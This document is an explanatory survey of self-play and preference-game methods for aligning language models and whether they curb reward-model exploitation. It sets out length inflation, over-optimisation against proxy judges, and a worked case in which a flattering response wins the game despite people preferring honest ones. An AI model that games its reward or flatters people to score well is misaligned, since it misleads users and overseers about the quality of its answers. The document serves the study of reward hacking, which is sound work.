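# Self-play and multi-policy adversarial training for aligning language models, and whether they avoid reward-model exploitation

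## What is reward-model exploitation, and how could a game prevent it?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known method for turning a language model that merely continues text into one that answers questions and follows instructions. People compare pairs of answers, a second model called the reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then trains to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model's predictions are imperfect, and training that pushes hard for a high score will eventually produce answers that score well because of those errors rather than because they are better. This is called reward-model exploitation, or reward hacking.

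Since about 2023, a growing number of researchers have treated this kind of training as a game. The language model plays against a copy of itself, an adversary that searches for errors in the reward, or an opponent that writes difficult prompts. Many of these researchers expect the competition to curb reward-model exploitation, though it may not.

### The standard pipeline

The usual reference point is InstructGPT, an OpenAI model whose training is described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). About 40 contractors wrote example answers, and a GPT-3 model learned to imitate them. Contractors then ranked four to nine responses to the same prompt, and a reward model learned from the pairwise comparisons within each ranking. In the last step, the reward model scored the language model's answers to new prompts, and training adjusted the language model's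 parameters to raise those scores. The prompts in this step, about 31,000 of them, had no human labels, so the reward model entirely replaced human judgment.

The language model being trained is called the policy, and it defines a probability distribution over responses to any prompt. Training aims at true preference, meaning what the people whose judgement the reward model imitates would prefer on careful inspection. This target is imprecise, since InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

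A reward model gives a prompt x and a response y a single number, r(x, y). To learn from comparisons it needs a link between scores and choices, and the standard link is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)]

Only the difference between the two scores matters. Equal scores give a 50% chance, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Training adjusts r until the formula assigns high probability to the choices people made. But the comparisons cover a tiny part of what a language model could write, so the score of a response unlike any in the data is an extrapolation.

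The policy π then trains to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where the average runs over prompts and over the policy's own responses. Here π₀ is the reference policy, the fixed starting model, which according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, is most often the instruction-tuned model. The second term is the KL penalty. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence is the average of log π(y | x) − log π₀(y | x) over the policy's responses. It is zero while the two models coincide, and it grows as the policy comes to favour responses that the reference policy would rarely give. The coefficient β sets the price of drifting. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, gave two reasons for paying it: the penalty deters the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer, and it keeps responses close to those the reward model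 saw in training.

### Answers that grow longer without improving

Length is the clearest case of exploitation. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) ran the pipeline on WebGPT, a set of long-form questions with human comparisons. Average answers grew from 100 to 230 tokens (word fragments), and the reward rose too. To measure how much of that rise came from length, they sorted answers into bins 20 tokens wide and compared scores before and after training within each bin. Only 2% of the gain remained within the bins, compared with 27% and 53% on two other datasets. They also trained a policy without the reward model, rewarding it only for approaching a target length. The resulting model beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons, against 58% for the model trained on the real reward, though the annotators were language models, which may be biased toward long answers.

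A stronger KL penalty helped only partly. With β tripled, WebGPT answers were 120 tokens long, but the reward gain shrank to about a quarter of its former size, and most of what remained still came from length. Newer models show a similar pattern. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary reinforcement learning lengthened Llama-3.1-8B's answers from 142 to 341 tokens, while ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with reference texts, rose only from 22.8 to 24.1.

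Some long answers are better, so a higher score for a longer answer does not by itself show exploitation, which is a claim about why the score rose. Researchers can measure over-optimisation, in which the judge's score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. (A judge is whatever decides the payoff in training, whether a reward model, a prompted language model or a rule.) Stiennon and colleagues observed over-optimisation when they trained summarisation policies with progressively weaker KL penalties and asked people to compare the results with reference summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but further optimisation made them worse, and in the most heavily optimised policies the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preference.

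### The gold-reward experiment

Mapping that curve precisely takes more human labels than most projects can afford. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers, treating its scores as the true preference. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the one it scored higher in each pair. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels, and then optimised the policy against a proxy only.

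 The gold score stayed out of training and served only to show what was happening to quality.

Gao and colleagues applied optimisation pressure in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n responses and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. They measured pressure by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-n, the gold score followed

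R = d(a − bd)

with a and b fitted to the data. Take a = 1 and b = 0.1. Quality climbs to a peak of 2.5 at d = 5, then falls, and by d = 10 it is back to zero, which is where the untrained policy began. (Real best-of-n runs stop well short of this. A value of d = 5 would need some 200 billion samples per prompt.) Gao and colleagues chose the formula from runs with n up to 1,000 and then checked it at n = 60,000, where it held. Reinforcement learning gave a curve of a slightly different shape, R = d(a − b log d), with its own coefficients.

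The two coefficients have a tentative interpretation. If the proxy were the gold score plus random noise, picking high scorers would partly pick lucky noise, so quality would still rise, but more slowly than the proxy score. A decline in quality needs another cause, most likely that the policy reaches responses unlike the proxy's training data, where the link between proxy and gold score weakens. Larger proxies had a smaller b. In these experiments, the KL penalty acted like early stopping, halting the policy sooner along the same curve without raising it. The researchers warned that this result could be sensitive to training settings. They also noted that their design cannot measure the gap between what labellers choose and what people really want.

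*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement-learning curve to methods that learn from comparisons without a separate reward model, so over-optimisation can occur even without one. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-model design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model to study how the safe amount of optimisation depends on data. The best achievable gain grew roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K the KL budget. Past a budget of about log M, extra drift adds no gain and risks over-optimisation. Once comparisons are the bottleneck, doubling the gain available from a thousand of them would take about a trillion.

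*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a 2026 survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues, attributes exploitation to three causes: compressing many human values into one score, optimising strongly, and having the policy and evaluator adapt to each other, which often leaves them with shared blind spots. The third cause matters most here because a game makes its players adapt to each other.

### Self-play and equilibrium

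Self-play means training a policy against copies of itself, its earlier versions, or itself in another role. Programs for chess and Go reached superhuman strength this way. Many alignment games are zero-sum, meaning that one player's gain is the other's loss. The usual solution to these games is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own.

Suppose two players each submit either a short or a long answer to the same question, and a judge picks the winner. The judge picks long over short 70% of the time and tosses a coin when the lengths match. The first player's chances of winning are then:

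| | Opponent plays short | Opponent plays long |
|---|---|---|
| First player plays short | 50% | 30% |
| First player plays long | 70% | 50% |

Subtracting 50% from every entry makes the game zero-sum. The only equilibrium is for both players to submit long answers, since a player who switched to short would drop from 50% to 30%. (In other games, such as rock-paper-scissors, players have to choose at random at equilibrium.) Now suppose people, on careful inspection, would pick the short answer 60% of the time. With their choices as the payoff, the only equilibrium is for both players to submit short answers. Solving the first game perfectly therefore yields the wrong behaviour, because its payoffs don't match what people would choose on careful inspection.

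Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens*, explain that, without a KL penalty, the equilibrium policy of a game like this wins at least half of its comparisons against any other policy. This formal guarantee concerns comparisons as the judge makes them, and the long answer in the table also meets it.

### Where the opponent can stand

In a preference game, the opponent supplies a rival response, and the payoff is the probability that the policy's response is preferred. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), an early statement of the idea, replaces the reward model with a preference model that estimates this probability from the two responses, then trains the policy toward the game's Nash equilibrium. Advocates expect less exploitation because the policy must do well against every rival instead of maximizing a single score, and because they think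 a preference model depends less on which responses were in its training data.

An opponent can also attack the reward model. In the scheme of Beigi and colleagues, a "Hacker" model searches a frozen reward model for exploits while an "Auditor" learns to recognise them. When the actual policy trains, the Auditor cuts the reward for suspicious responses, which is meant to stop the policy from gaining reward through errors the Hacker has already found.

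The opponent can also write the prompts. It acts as an attacker, looking for requests that make the policy misbehave, and the policy, as defender, learns to handle them. Advocates expect this to reduce behaviour that satisfies the judge only on familiar prompts, because the attacker keeps supplying cases that a fixed set of prompts would miss.

These roles can overlap. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) describes one kind of self-play as a contest between the policy and a reward player built from the same model and its earlier snapshots, so the rival and the reward are hard to tell apart.

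In chess and Go, the rules determine who has won, so players can't exploit an error in the result. Alignment games instead rely on a judge, which is often a model trained on the same comparisons as an ordinary reward model. Any such scheme should be assessed by where its information about true preference comes from. The source may be comparisons that people made before training began, fresh labels on the policy's latest responses, human-written examples, or a rule that can check whether an answer is correct.

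The upper limit derived by Aouad and colleagues applies to any policy that learns about quality only from the M comparisons, whatever the training procedure. Within their model, a game played on a fixed set of comparisons therefore cannot exceed it, though the game could still bring the policy closer to the limit or stop it from getting worse after the curve peaks. The model also assumes that the pairs were chosen in advance, without any knowledge of their quality. That assumption does not hold if a game is used to find responses the judge is likely to get wrong, and people are then asked about those responses.

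## How does a language model play a preference game against itself?

In the example with short and long answers, each player had two choices, so the payoffs fit in a small table. A language model can write an enormous number of responses to any prompt, so a game between language models needs a rule that gives a payoff for every pair of responses. That rule is the preference function P(y ≻ y′ | x), the probability that the judge picks response y over response y′ for prompt x. The probability that the judge picks y and the probability that it picks y′ add up to 1, so a response has a 50% chance against itself.

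The players choose whole policies, not single responses. The payoff to policy π against policy π′ is its average win rate,

P(π ≻ π′) = E[P(y ≻ y′ | x)]

where the average runs over prompts, over responses y from π and over responses y′ from π′. The opponent gets the remainder, 1 − P(π ≻ π′). Each player looks for the policy whose worst result is as good as possible:

π* = arg max over π of [ min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′) ]

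No player can guarantee winning more than half of the comparisons, because the opponent can copy that player's policy and bring the win rate to 50%. The minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928, shows that π* guarantees half. According to the theorem, the highest win rate v that one player can guarantee is also the lowest to which the other player can hold it. The other player can therefore guarantee 1 − v. Since both players face the same game, v = 1 − v, so v = ½. π* therefore wins at least half of its comparisons against any policy, and the game is at a Nash equilibrium when both players use it.

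### Preferences that run in a circle

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers. The judge picks A over B 80% of the time, B over C 70% of the time, and C over A 60% of the time. The row answer's chances of winning are then:

| | Against A | Against B | Against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 80% | 40% |
| B | 20% | 50% | 70% |
| C | 60% | 30% | 50% |

No reward model can reproduce this table, because it would have to score A above B, B above C, and C above A. A policy that always gives the same answer loses to some other answer more than half the time.

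The equilibrium is a mixture that plays A with probability 1/3, B with 1/6 and C with 1/2. Against this mixture, A wins 1/3 × 0.5 + 1/6 × 0.8 + 1/2 × 0.4 = 0.5 of the time. The same sum gives 0.5 for both B and C, so no rival can win more than 50% of the time, whatever mixture it plays. C is the most common answer because it beats A, which has the largest winning margin in the table.

Cycles like this can arise even when each person's preferences are consistent. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* includes an example with three people who rank three responses in different orders. Two of them prefer the first response to the second, two prefer the second to the third, and two prefer the third to the first.

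A reward model trained on cyclic preferences still produces scores, but they depend on which responses the labellers saw. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* proves that the best-fitting Bradley–Terry model reproduces each response's average win rate against the distribution that supplied the training pairs. If A, B and C appear equally often, A has the highest average (57%) and gets the top score. A policy that maximises the score then always answers A, which loses to C 60% of the time. If new training pairs come from a policy that answers A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each, C's average is 56% and A's is 52%, so the refitted reward model scores C highest. An ideal preference model would give the same win rates in both cases because it estimates each pair separately. With limited data, a real one also depends on which pairs it was trained on.

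It is less clear how much this matters for real data. In the same paper's summarisation experiment, a preference model agreed with human raters on about 78% of test pairs, and a reward model of the same size on 76%. The preference model takes both summaries as input, which might improve its accuracy even if no preferences were cyclic.

Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give another reason to avoid scores. If half of the raters like one answer and half like another, a tiny error in the reward model makes the policy give only one of them. The game can fail in the same way, because a preference model with the same error would put one answer at, say, 51% against the other, and the only equilibrium would be to give that answer every time. Without a KL penalty, the game requires a variety of answers only where preferences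 form a cycle.

Swamy and colleagues also note that if some score does explain the preferences, the equilibrium is the policy that maximises it. When the choice of policy is restricted, though, maximising the average score and maximising the win rate can lead to different policies, because a win rate cannot exceed 100% while a score has no ceiling. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* gives an example with three answers that score 0, log 9 and log 2, in which the policy must give the zero-scoring answer exactly twice as often as the top-scoring one. Mixing those two answers yields the highest average score, 0.73 against 0.69 for the middle answer, but the middle answer wins slightly more than half of its comparisons with the mixture. The ceiling on win rates could limit one form of exploitation, since a response with an absurdly high score can do no better than win every comparison, but it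 doesn't help when the judge confidently picks the wrong response.

### Why the policy circles and its average does not

The most direct way for a model to play against itself is to find the best reply to its current policy and switch to that reply. In the example, this cycles forever, because the best reply to A is C, the best reply to C is B, and the best reply to B is A. *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) rejects this greedy scheme as unstable. Like most work in this area, it instead trains the policy to improve against its current version while staying close to that version.

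In the simplest version, the next policy maximises

η · P(π ≻ πₜ) − KL(π ‖ πₜ)

where πₜ is the policy at step t and η is the step size. To solve this, take the derivative with respect to the probability of each response y, with a multiplier that keeps the probabilities summing to 1. At the maximum, η · P(y ≻ πₜ) − log[π(y)/πₜ(y)] has to be the same for every response. Rearranging gives the multiplicative-weights update:

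πₜ₊₁(y) = πₜ(y) · exp(η · P(y ≻ πₜ)) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Responses that do well against the current policy become more likely, and the others become less likely.

The example starts from an even mixture with η = 1. A wins 56.7% of the time against the mixture, while B and C win 46.7% each. One update raises A's share to about 0.356 and lowers B's and C's to about 0.322 each. This moves C further from its equilibrium share of one half.

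Later updates correct this and overshoot. A keeps gaining until it is common enough for C, which beats it, to gain as well. As C becomes common, B gains, which in turn lets A gain again. Close to the equilibrium, one cycle takes about 63 updates at this step size. The policy never settles, and with a fixed step size it drifts outwards. The first update raises its KL divergence from the equilibrium from 0.0872 to 0.0883.

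The average of the policies over a lap is much closer to the equilibrium than the individual policies are. Each update changes the log of the ratio between two answers' probabilities by η times the difference in their win rates. If the probabilities return to roughly where they started, these differences must have cancelled out over the lap. A, B and C therefore did equally well against the average policy, and this is only possible if that average is the equilibrium. Smaller steps reduce the outward drift, so the formal results use a smaller η when more updates are planned.

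The usual measure of remaining error in these results is the duality gap. In an unpenalised game, it is twice the amount by which the strongest rival's win rate against the policy exceeds 50%. In the example, the gap is 0.13 for an even mixture, 0.2 for a policy that always answers A, and zero for the equilibrium.

The difference between the average and the last iterate matters in practice for language models, because sampling from the average means storing every past policy and picking one at random for each response. Developers normally keep only one model, and a guarantee about the average does not cover it.

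### Playing with a single copy

Swamy and colleagues prove that training one model is enough for a two-player preference game, because two copies that start out identical and apply the same update to mirrored payoffs remain identical after every step. Their method, Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO), samples several attempts from one policy, has the judge compare them, and uses each attempt's share of wins as its reward. It does not penalize the policy for moving away from a fixed reference policy. The guarantee applies to the average policy and holds for any no-regret update (one whose average payoff catches up with that of the best fixed choice in hindsight), such as multiplicative weights.

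Swamy and colleagues tested SPO on simulated continuous-control tasks, not language models. They compared it with a method that repeatedly trains a reward model and then optimises against it, under four kinds of preference:

- When a single reward explained all the comparisons, SPO needed fewer samples to learn.
- When the researchers randomly flipped some of the comparisons, the two methods learned about equally well, though SPO had no reward model to train.
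- SPO also learned a rule that depended on the whole attempt: earn as much reward as possible over the first three quarters without crossing a threshold in the last.
- In the cyclic case, which combined the preferences of several groups, SPO consistently came close to the equilibrium mixture, while the reward-model method always settled on one fixed behaviour.

The researchers defined these preferences themselves, so the experiments show how well SPO optimises a given judge but not what happens when the judge is wrong.

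### One training round, step by step

SPO relies on standard reinforcement-learning algorithms, which are hard to keep stable on large language models. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, turned the multiplicative-weights update into an ordinary regression problem. Their method, SPPO, shares most of its name with SPO, but they developed it independently. Taking logs of the update gives

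log[πₜ₊₁(y)/πₜ(y)] = η · P(y ≻ πₜ) − log Z

The left side is how much more likely the new policy makes a response, and the right side is a target. SPPO trains the new policy to minimise the squared difference between the two. Z involves every possible response, so SPPO replaces log Z with η/2, which leaves the loss

( log[π(y)/πₜ(y)] − η · [P(y ≻ πₜ) − ½] )²

A response's probability should rise if it wins more than half its comparisons, fall if it wins fewer than half, and stay the same if it wins exactly half.

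A round of training then goes as follows:

1. The current policy writes five responses to each of about 20,000 prompts, a third of a public collection called UltraFeedback.
2. PairRM, a preference model with 0.4 billion parameters, compares the five responses with one another. A response's average result estimates its win rate against the whole policy.
3. SPPO keeps the highest- and lowest-scoring responses for each prompt, together with their estimated win rates.
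4. Training adjusts the policy to reduce the squared loss on these responses.
5. The new policy becomes the opponent, and the next round starts with new prompts.

Wu and colleagues ran three rounds of self-play. Human judgement entered only through the comparisons used to train PairRM, and nobody labelled the policy's responses during training. The researchers also chose the training settings that gave the best PairRM win rate on held-out prompts.

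The theory covers the average of the policies, whose duality gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√T after T exact updates. The practical method differs considerably from this. In the three-answer example with η = 1, log Z is 0.501, so replacing it with η/2, or 0.5, makes almost no difference. But Wu and colleagues set η to 1,000. At that value log Z would be about 566, while η/2 is 500, and an exact update would move practically all the probability to A. A response that wins 60% of its comparisons has a target of 100, and reaching it would multiply the response's probability by e¹⁰⁰. One pass over the data at a low learning rate presumably stops far short of this, so the length of training, rather than the formula, would mostly limit how far the policy moves.

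### Learning from differences between responses

Direct Nash Optimization (DNO), which Rosset and colleagues proposed in 2024, starts from the same update but avoids Z altogether. Subtracting the log equation for one response from the equation for another cancels log Z, which is the same for both. For responses y₁ and y₂, define

Δ = (1/η) · { log[π(y₁)/πₜ(y₁)] − log[π(y₂)/πₜ(y₂)] }

An exact update would make Δ equal to the difference between the two responses' win rates against the current policy. DNO converts both Δ and this difference into probabilities with the logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). It then trains the policy with a cross-entropy loss, using the probability from the win rates as the target for the probability from Δ. If y₁ wins 70% of the time and y₂ wins 30%, the difference is 0.4 and the target probability is about 60%. The loss is contrastive, meaning it depends only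 on how the two responses compare.

As in SPPO, the game has no penalty for moving away from a fixed reference policy, and the guarantee of reaching equilibrium applies to the average policy. Each exact update also produces a policy that beats the previous one, but this may not lead to overall progress if preferences are cyclic. If B beats A, C beats B, and A beats C, training could move from A to B to C and back to A.

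In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) re-implemented the practical version of DNO and listed where it departs from the theory. A stronger "teacher" model writes an additional response to each prompt, and an annotator model scores this response and five from the policy on a scale from 0 to 6. The method keeps only pairs with a large difference in score and trains on them with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a contrastive loss that treats the higher-scoring response as the certain winner. DNO's own target, by contrast, can never exceed 73%, because win rates differ by at most 1. Rosset and colleagues rescaled the quantities to bring the target closer to certainty, but a large difference in ratings is not the same as a large difference in win rates. Tsai and colleagues conclude that the theoretical guarantees do not carry over to the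 practical method. The teacher's responses also bring in information from outside the game, so any improvement may come partly from imitating a better model.

### Adding a fixed anchor

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* changes the game itself by adding the KL penalty from the standard pipeline, with a coefficient τ:

P(π ≻ π′) − τ · KL(π ‖ π₀) + τ · KL(π′ ‖ π₀)

Each player is now penalized for drifting from the reference policy π₀. This game has exactly one equilibrium, but the guarantee that the equilibrium policy wins half the time is weaker, because a rival that has drifted further from π₀ may beat it. The margin grows with τ and with the additional distance.

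The penalty also changes which answers the equilibrium favours. In the three-answer game, C is more common than A without the penalty, but with τ = 0.1 and an even mixture as the reference, the equilibrium gives A about 44% of the time and C about 37%.

In return, the last policy can converge. The paper's algorithm, Nash-MD (MD stands for mirror descent, the family of methods to which multiplicative weights belongs), does not play against the current policy. Its opponent is a geometric mixture,

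πₜ(y)^(1−ητ) · π₀(y)^(ητ)

rescaled to sum to 1. Nash-MD starts from this mixture and makes a multiplicative-weights update against it. Every step therefore pulls the policy a little towards the reference, which damps the circling. After T exact steps with a suitably shrinking step size, the KL divergence between the equilibrium and the last policy is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)).

This bound is very loose at the small τ used in practice. At τ = 0.008, the value in the paper's main comparison, it falls below 1 only after about 125,000 exact steps. The language-model version also takes a single gradient step where the theory requires solving a whole optimisation problem, and it mixes the two models one token at a time, which is not the same as mixing their probabilities for whole responses.

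The experiment used TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts and summaries. The researchers trained a preference model with 3 billion parameters on 92,820 human comparisons, then trained a smaller summarisation model against several kinds of opponent. They also trained an ordinary RLHF policy against a reward model. A much larger language model, PaLM 2 Large, judged the finished policies:

| Opponent during training | Win rate against the starting model | Win rate against the RLHF policy |
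|---|---|---|
| Current policy (pure self-play) | 98.3% | 48.9% |
| Mixture with weight 0.125 on the reference | 98.2% | 59.8% |
| Mixture with weight 0.75 on the reference | 96.5% | 28.4% |
| Reference policy only | 94.3% | 14.8% |

A policy trained only against the starting model learned to beat it but did badly against other policies. Training against a mixture that leaned slightly towards the reference worked best, and the resulting policy beat pure self-play 59.2% of the time. The experiment provides less evidence about how games compare with reward models. Pure self-play did no better than RLHF, the two approaches used different learned judges, and people did not judge the final summaries. The researchers also said they did not intend the experiment to show that one method was superior.

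Iterative Nash Policy Optimization (INPO), the method of Zhang and colleagues, solves the same penalised game but plays against the current policy, which is easier to sample from than a mixture. It also removes the need to estimate win rates. The policy writes two responses, the judge names a winner y_w and a loser y_l, and training minimises

( log[π(y_w)/π(y_l)] − ητ · log[π₀(y_w)/π₀(y_l)] − (1 − ητ) · log[πₜ(y_w)/πₜ(y_l)] − η/2 )²

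The loss trains the new policy to favour the winner by η/2 more than a blend of the reference and current policies does. A single comparison is noisy, because a good response sometimes loses. But both responses come from the current policy, so each response is compared with others in proportion to how often that policy produces them. With enough pairs, the loss has the same minimum as one built from exact win rates.

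Zhang and colleagues prove that both the average policy and the last policy converge, and that the last policy's KL divergence from equilibrium shrinks in proportion to 1/T. They assume that every policy along the way gives each response a probability within a fixed factor of the reference policy's. In experiments, they ran three rounds from a Llama-3-8B model and tried two judges. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers with reference answers, the length-controlled win rate was 42.6% with a preference model as judge and 37.6% with a Bradley–Terry reward model. The two judges were trained separately, so the gap may reflect their general quality as much as the preference model's ability to represent cycles.

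### Moving the anchor

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) argue in *Magnetic Preference Optimization* that a penalised game has the wrong equilibrium. Their method, MPO, keeps the penalty but periodically replaces the reference, which they call a magnet. In theory, the policy first converges to the equilibrium of the game with the original reference. That equilibrium then becomes the new reference, and the process repeats. Each stage ends closer to the equilibrium of the unpenalised game, and the final policy converges to it without averaging. Within a stage, the error shrinks by a constant factor per step, but the theorem about the sequence of stages gives no convergence rate.

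The practical version replaces the opponent and the reference together every fixed number of steps, so the policy trains against an unchanging opponent within each stage. If a stage runs to completion, it is equivalent to one multiplicative-weights update with a step size of 1/α, where α is the strength of the pull towards the magnet. This update circles in the three-answer example, and the theorem about the last policy does not cover it.

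The experiments suggest that changing the opponent helps. Wang and colleagues used MPO to train a Gemma-2B model for safety over three rounds, then had GPT-4o compare its answers with those of the starting model. The trained model won 79.5% of the comparisons and lost 9.6%. A model trained without self-play on the same number of prompts won 30.1% and lost 15.7%. The remaining comparisons were ties. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to overfitting to a fixed opponent, which is consistent with the summarisation experiment, where training only against the reference did poorly. Holding the reference fixed also did worse than updating it.

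Their objection to the penalty assumes that the unpenalised game reflects what people want, but the payoffs come from a learned preference model. Replacing the reference at every stage also removes any fixed limit on how far the policy can move from its starting point, so the policy can fit the preference model more closely, including the model's mistakes.

### What the guarantees assume

| Method | Penalty tied to a fixed reference | What converges in theory | Main departures in practice |
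|---|---|---|---|
| SPO | No | Average policy | Standard reinforcement learning replaces the exact update |
| SPPO | No | Average policy | Five samples per prompt, a constant in place of log Z, last policy kept |
| DNO | No | Average policy | Teacher responses, rating scores, DPO loss, one policy kept |
| Nash-MD | Yes | Last policy | One gradient step per update, mixing token by token |
| INPO | Yes | Average and last policy | Three rounds on a limited set of pairs |
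| MPO | No, the reference moves | Last policy | Opponent fixed within each stage |

All of these results assume that each update is exact or accurate to within a known error. SPPO and DNO also require that the model can represent the updated policy, which nobody can guarantee for a neural network. The practical versions estimate win rates from a handful of samples and stop after a few rounds, while the theorems describe what happens as the number of rounds grows.

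The other assumption the proofs share is that the judge, P, is known, so a perfect solution is only as good as the judge, as with the short and long answers. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* also describes a version without a preference model, in which a person compares each pair of responses as soon as the policy writes them. This would remove the learned judge's errors but require a person to make every comparison, and the paper's experiments used a trained preference model.

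Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026), in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, analyze how a preference model's errors affect methods that leave the language model's weights unchanged. One of these methods draws N responses from the reference policy, has a preference model compare every pair, and solves the resulting small game exactly. With enough samples, the duality gap under the true preference is at most 3εC. Here ε is the preference model's typical error on pairs of responses from the reference policy, and C measures how thinly that policy covers the possible responses, calculated as 1 divided by the probability of the rarest one. They also construct cases in which the gap is proportional to εC, so no algorithm can improve on the bound by more than a constant factor.

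With three equally likely responses, C is 3, and a typical error of 0.05 allows a gap of up to 0.45. If one response has a probability of 1 in 1,000, C is at least 1,000, and the bound is uninformative unless ε is below about 0.0003. Language models assign far smaller probabilities to most possible responses. A preference model can therefore be accurate on ordinary responses and still lead to the wrong equilibrium because of errors on responses the reference policy almost never produces.

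## Does a preference game stop the policy exploiting the judge?

A trained judge makes mistakes, so the practical question is whether a policy trained by self-play exploits those mistakes less than one trained to maximise a reward.

### Why a game might help

One argument for the game is that its judge can represent cyclic preferences. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that researchers have found such preferences in human data. But the game requires solving a max-min problem, which *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) says is harder than the ordinary optimisation in RLHF.

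How much error a preference game removes depends on how often preferences form cycles (A over B, B over C, but C over A). *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* (Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) measured this for PairRM, the small preference model that SPPO uses as its judge. On summaries written by language models, only 1.4% of triples formed a cycle, and the best-fitting set of scores differed from PairRM's probabilities by about 3 percentage points on average. These figures describe PairRM, not people, but they suggest that a reward model could reproduce most of PairRM's judgments, including the wrong ones.

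Self-play also keeps the comparisons up to date, because each round uses responses from the current policy. In most of these methods, however, the judge stays fixed, so it has to extrapolate to unfamiliar responses just as a frozen reward model would.

The remaining argument is that win rates have a ceiling. Suppose a flaw in a reward model gives some garbled response a score of 50, while ordinary responses score about 0. A policy that writes the garbled response 1% of the time raises its average reward by 0.5, which could easily outweigh a real improvement. In the game, the same change raises the win rate by at most half a percentage point. But the ceiling doesn't help when the judge consistently favors the wrong response by a modest margin.

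### A flattering response that wins the game

Suppose a prompt has one flattering response, H, and many honest responses that tie with one another. The judge picks H over any honest response 60% of the time, but people who inspected the responses carefully would pick H only 20% of the time. These preferences contain no cycle and no extreme win rate.

Suppose the opponent gives H a fraction h of the time. Under the judge, H wins 0.5h + 0.6(1 − h) = 0.6 − 0.1h of its comparisons, and an honest response wins 0.4h + 0.5(1 − h) = 0.5 − 0.1h. H's win rate is 0.1 higher whatever the opponent does, so without a KL penalty the only equilibrium is to always give H. That policy meets the formal guarantee of winning at least half of its comparisons against any rival under the judge, but an honest policy would beat it 80% of the time under true preference.

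Now add a KL penalty of strength t, and suppose the reference policy gives H 1% of the time. At equilibrium the policy is the best reply to itself, and the calculation behind the multiplicative-weights update shows that such a policy has the form

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(P(y ≻ π)/t)

Dividing the probability of H by the total probability of the honest responses cancels the constant of proportionality and leaves only the difference in win rates, which is 0.1:

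h/(1 − h) = (0.01/0.99) · exp(0.1/t) = (1/99) · exp(0.1/t)

At t = 0.1 the exponential is about 2.7, so the odds are 0.027 to 1. At t = 0.01 it is about 22,000, so the odds are 222 to 1.

| Penalty strength t | Share of H at equilibrium | Win rate against the reference, under the judge | Win rate against the reference, under true preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.7% | 50.2% | 49.5% |
| 0.02 | 60.0% | 55.9% | 32.3% |
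| 0.01 | 99.6% | 59.9% | 20.4% |

This over-optimisation occurs even though the players have solved the game exactly. The penalty limits the damage but doesn't correct the judge's error, because the formula doesn't include true preference. It would suppress H just as much if H were an excellent response that the reference policy rarely wrote. To choose a safe penalty strength, a developer needs to know how large the judge's errors are, and exploitation goes from almost harmless to almost complete within a tenfold reduction in that strength. At τ = 0.008, the strength used in the main comparison of *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, this policy would give H more than 99.9% of the time.

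H's rarity in the reference policy offers only weak protection. If H makes up 1% of that policy's responses, it reaches half of all responses when t falls to about 0.022. If H were ten thousand times rarer, t would only have to fall to about 0.007.

Ordinary RLHF gives the same set of policies as the game. A Bradley–Terry reward model that matches the judge scores H higher by log(0.6/0.4), or 0.405, and the odds of H become (1/99) · exp(0.405/β). With β = 0.1, the policy gives H 37% of the time, against 2.7% for the game with t = 0.1. The game looks much safer only because the two coefficients are on different scales, and raising β to 0.405 gives exactly the game's policy. Here, the choice between a game and a reward only changes which of these policies a given coefficient produces.

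### Nine rounds of SPPO

SPPO has no penalty tied to a fixed reference policy, and Wu and colleagues stopped it after three rounds. Tang, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *RSPO*, a paper at the ICML machine-learning conference, repeated the method on Mistral-7B-Instruct, again with PairRM as the judge, and continued to nine. The results on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a different and much larger model makes the comparisons, included:

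| Round | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.4% | 24.0% | 1,802 |
| 3 | 29.2% | 29.8% | 2,051 |
| 6 | 28.0% | 31.0% | 2,435 |
| 8 | 22.9% | 28.3% | 2,691 |
| 9 | 24.5% | 28.6% | 3,402 |

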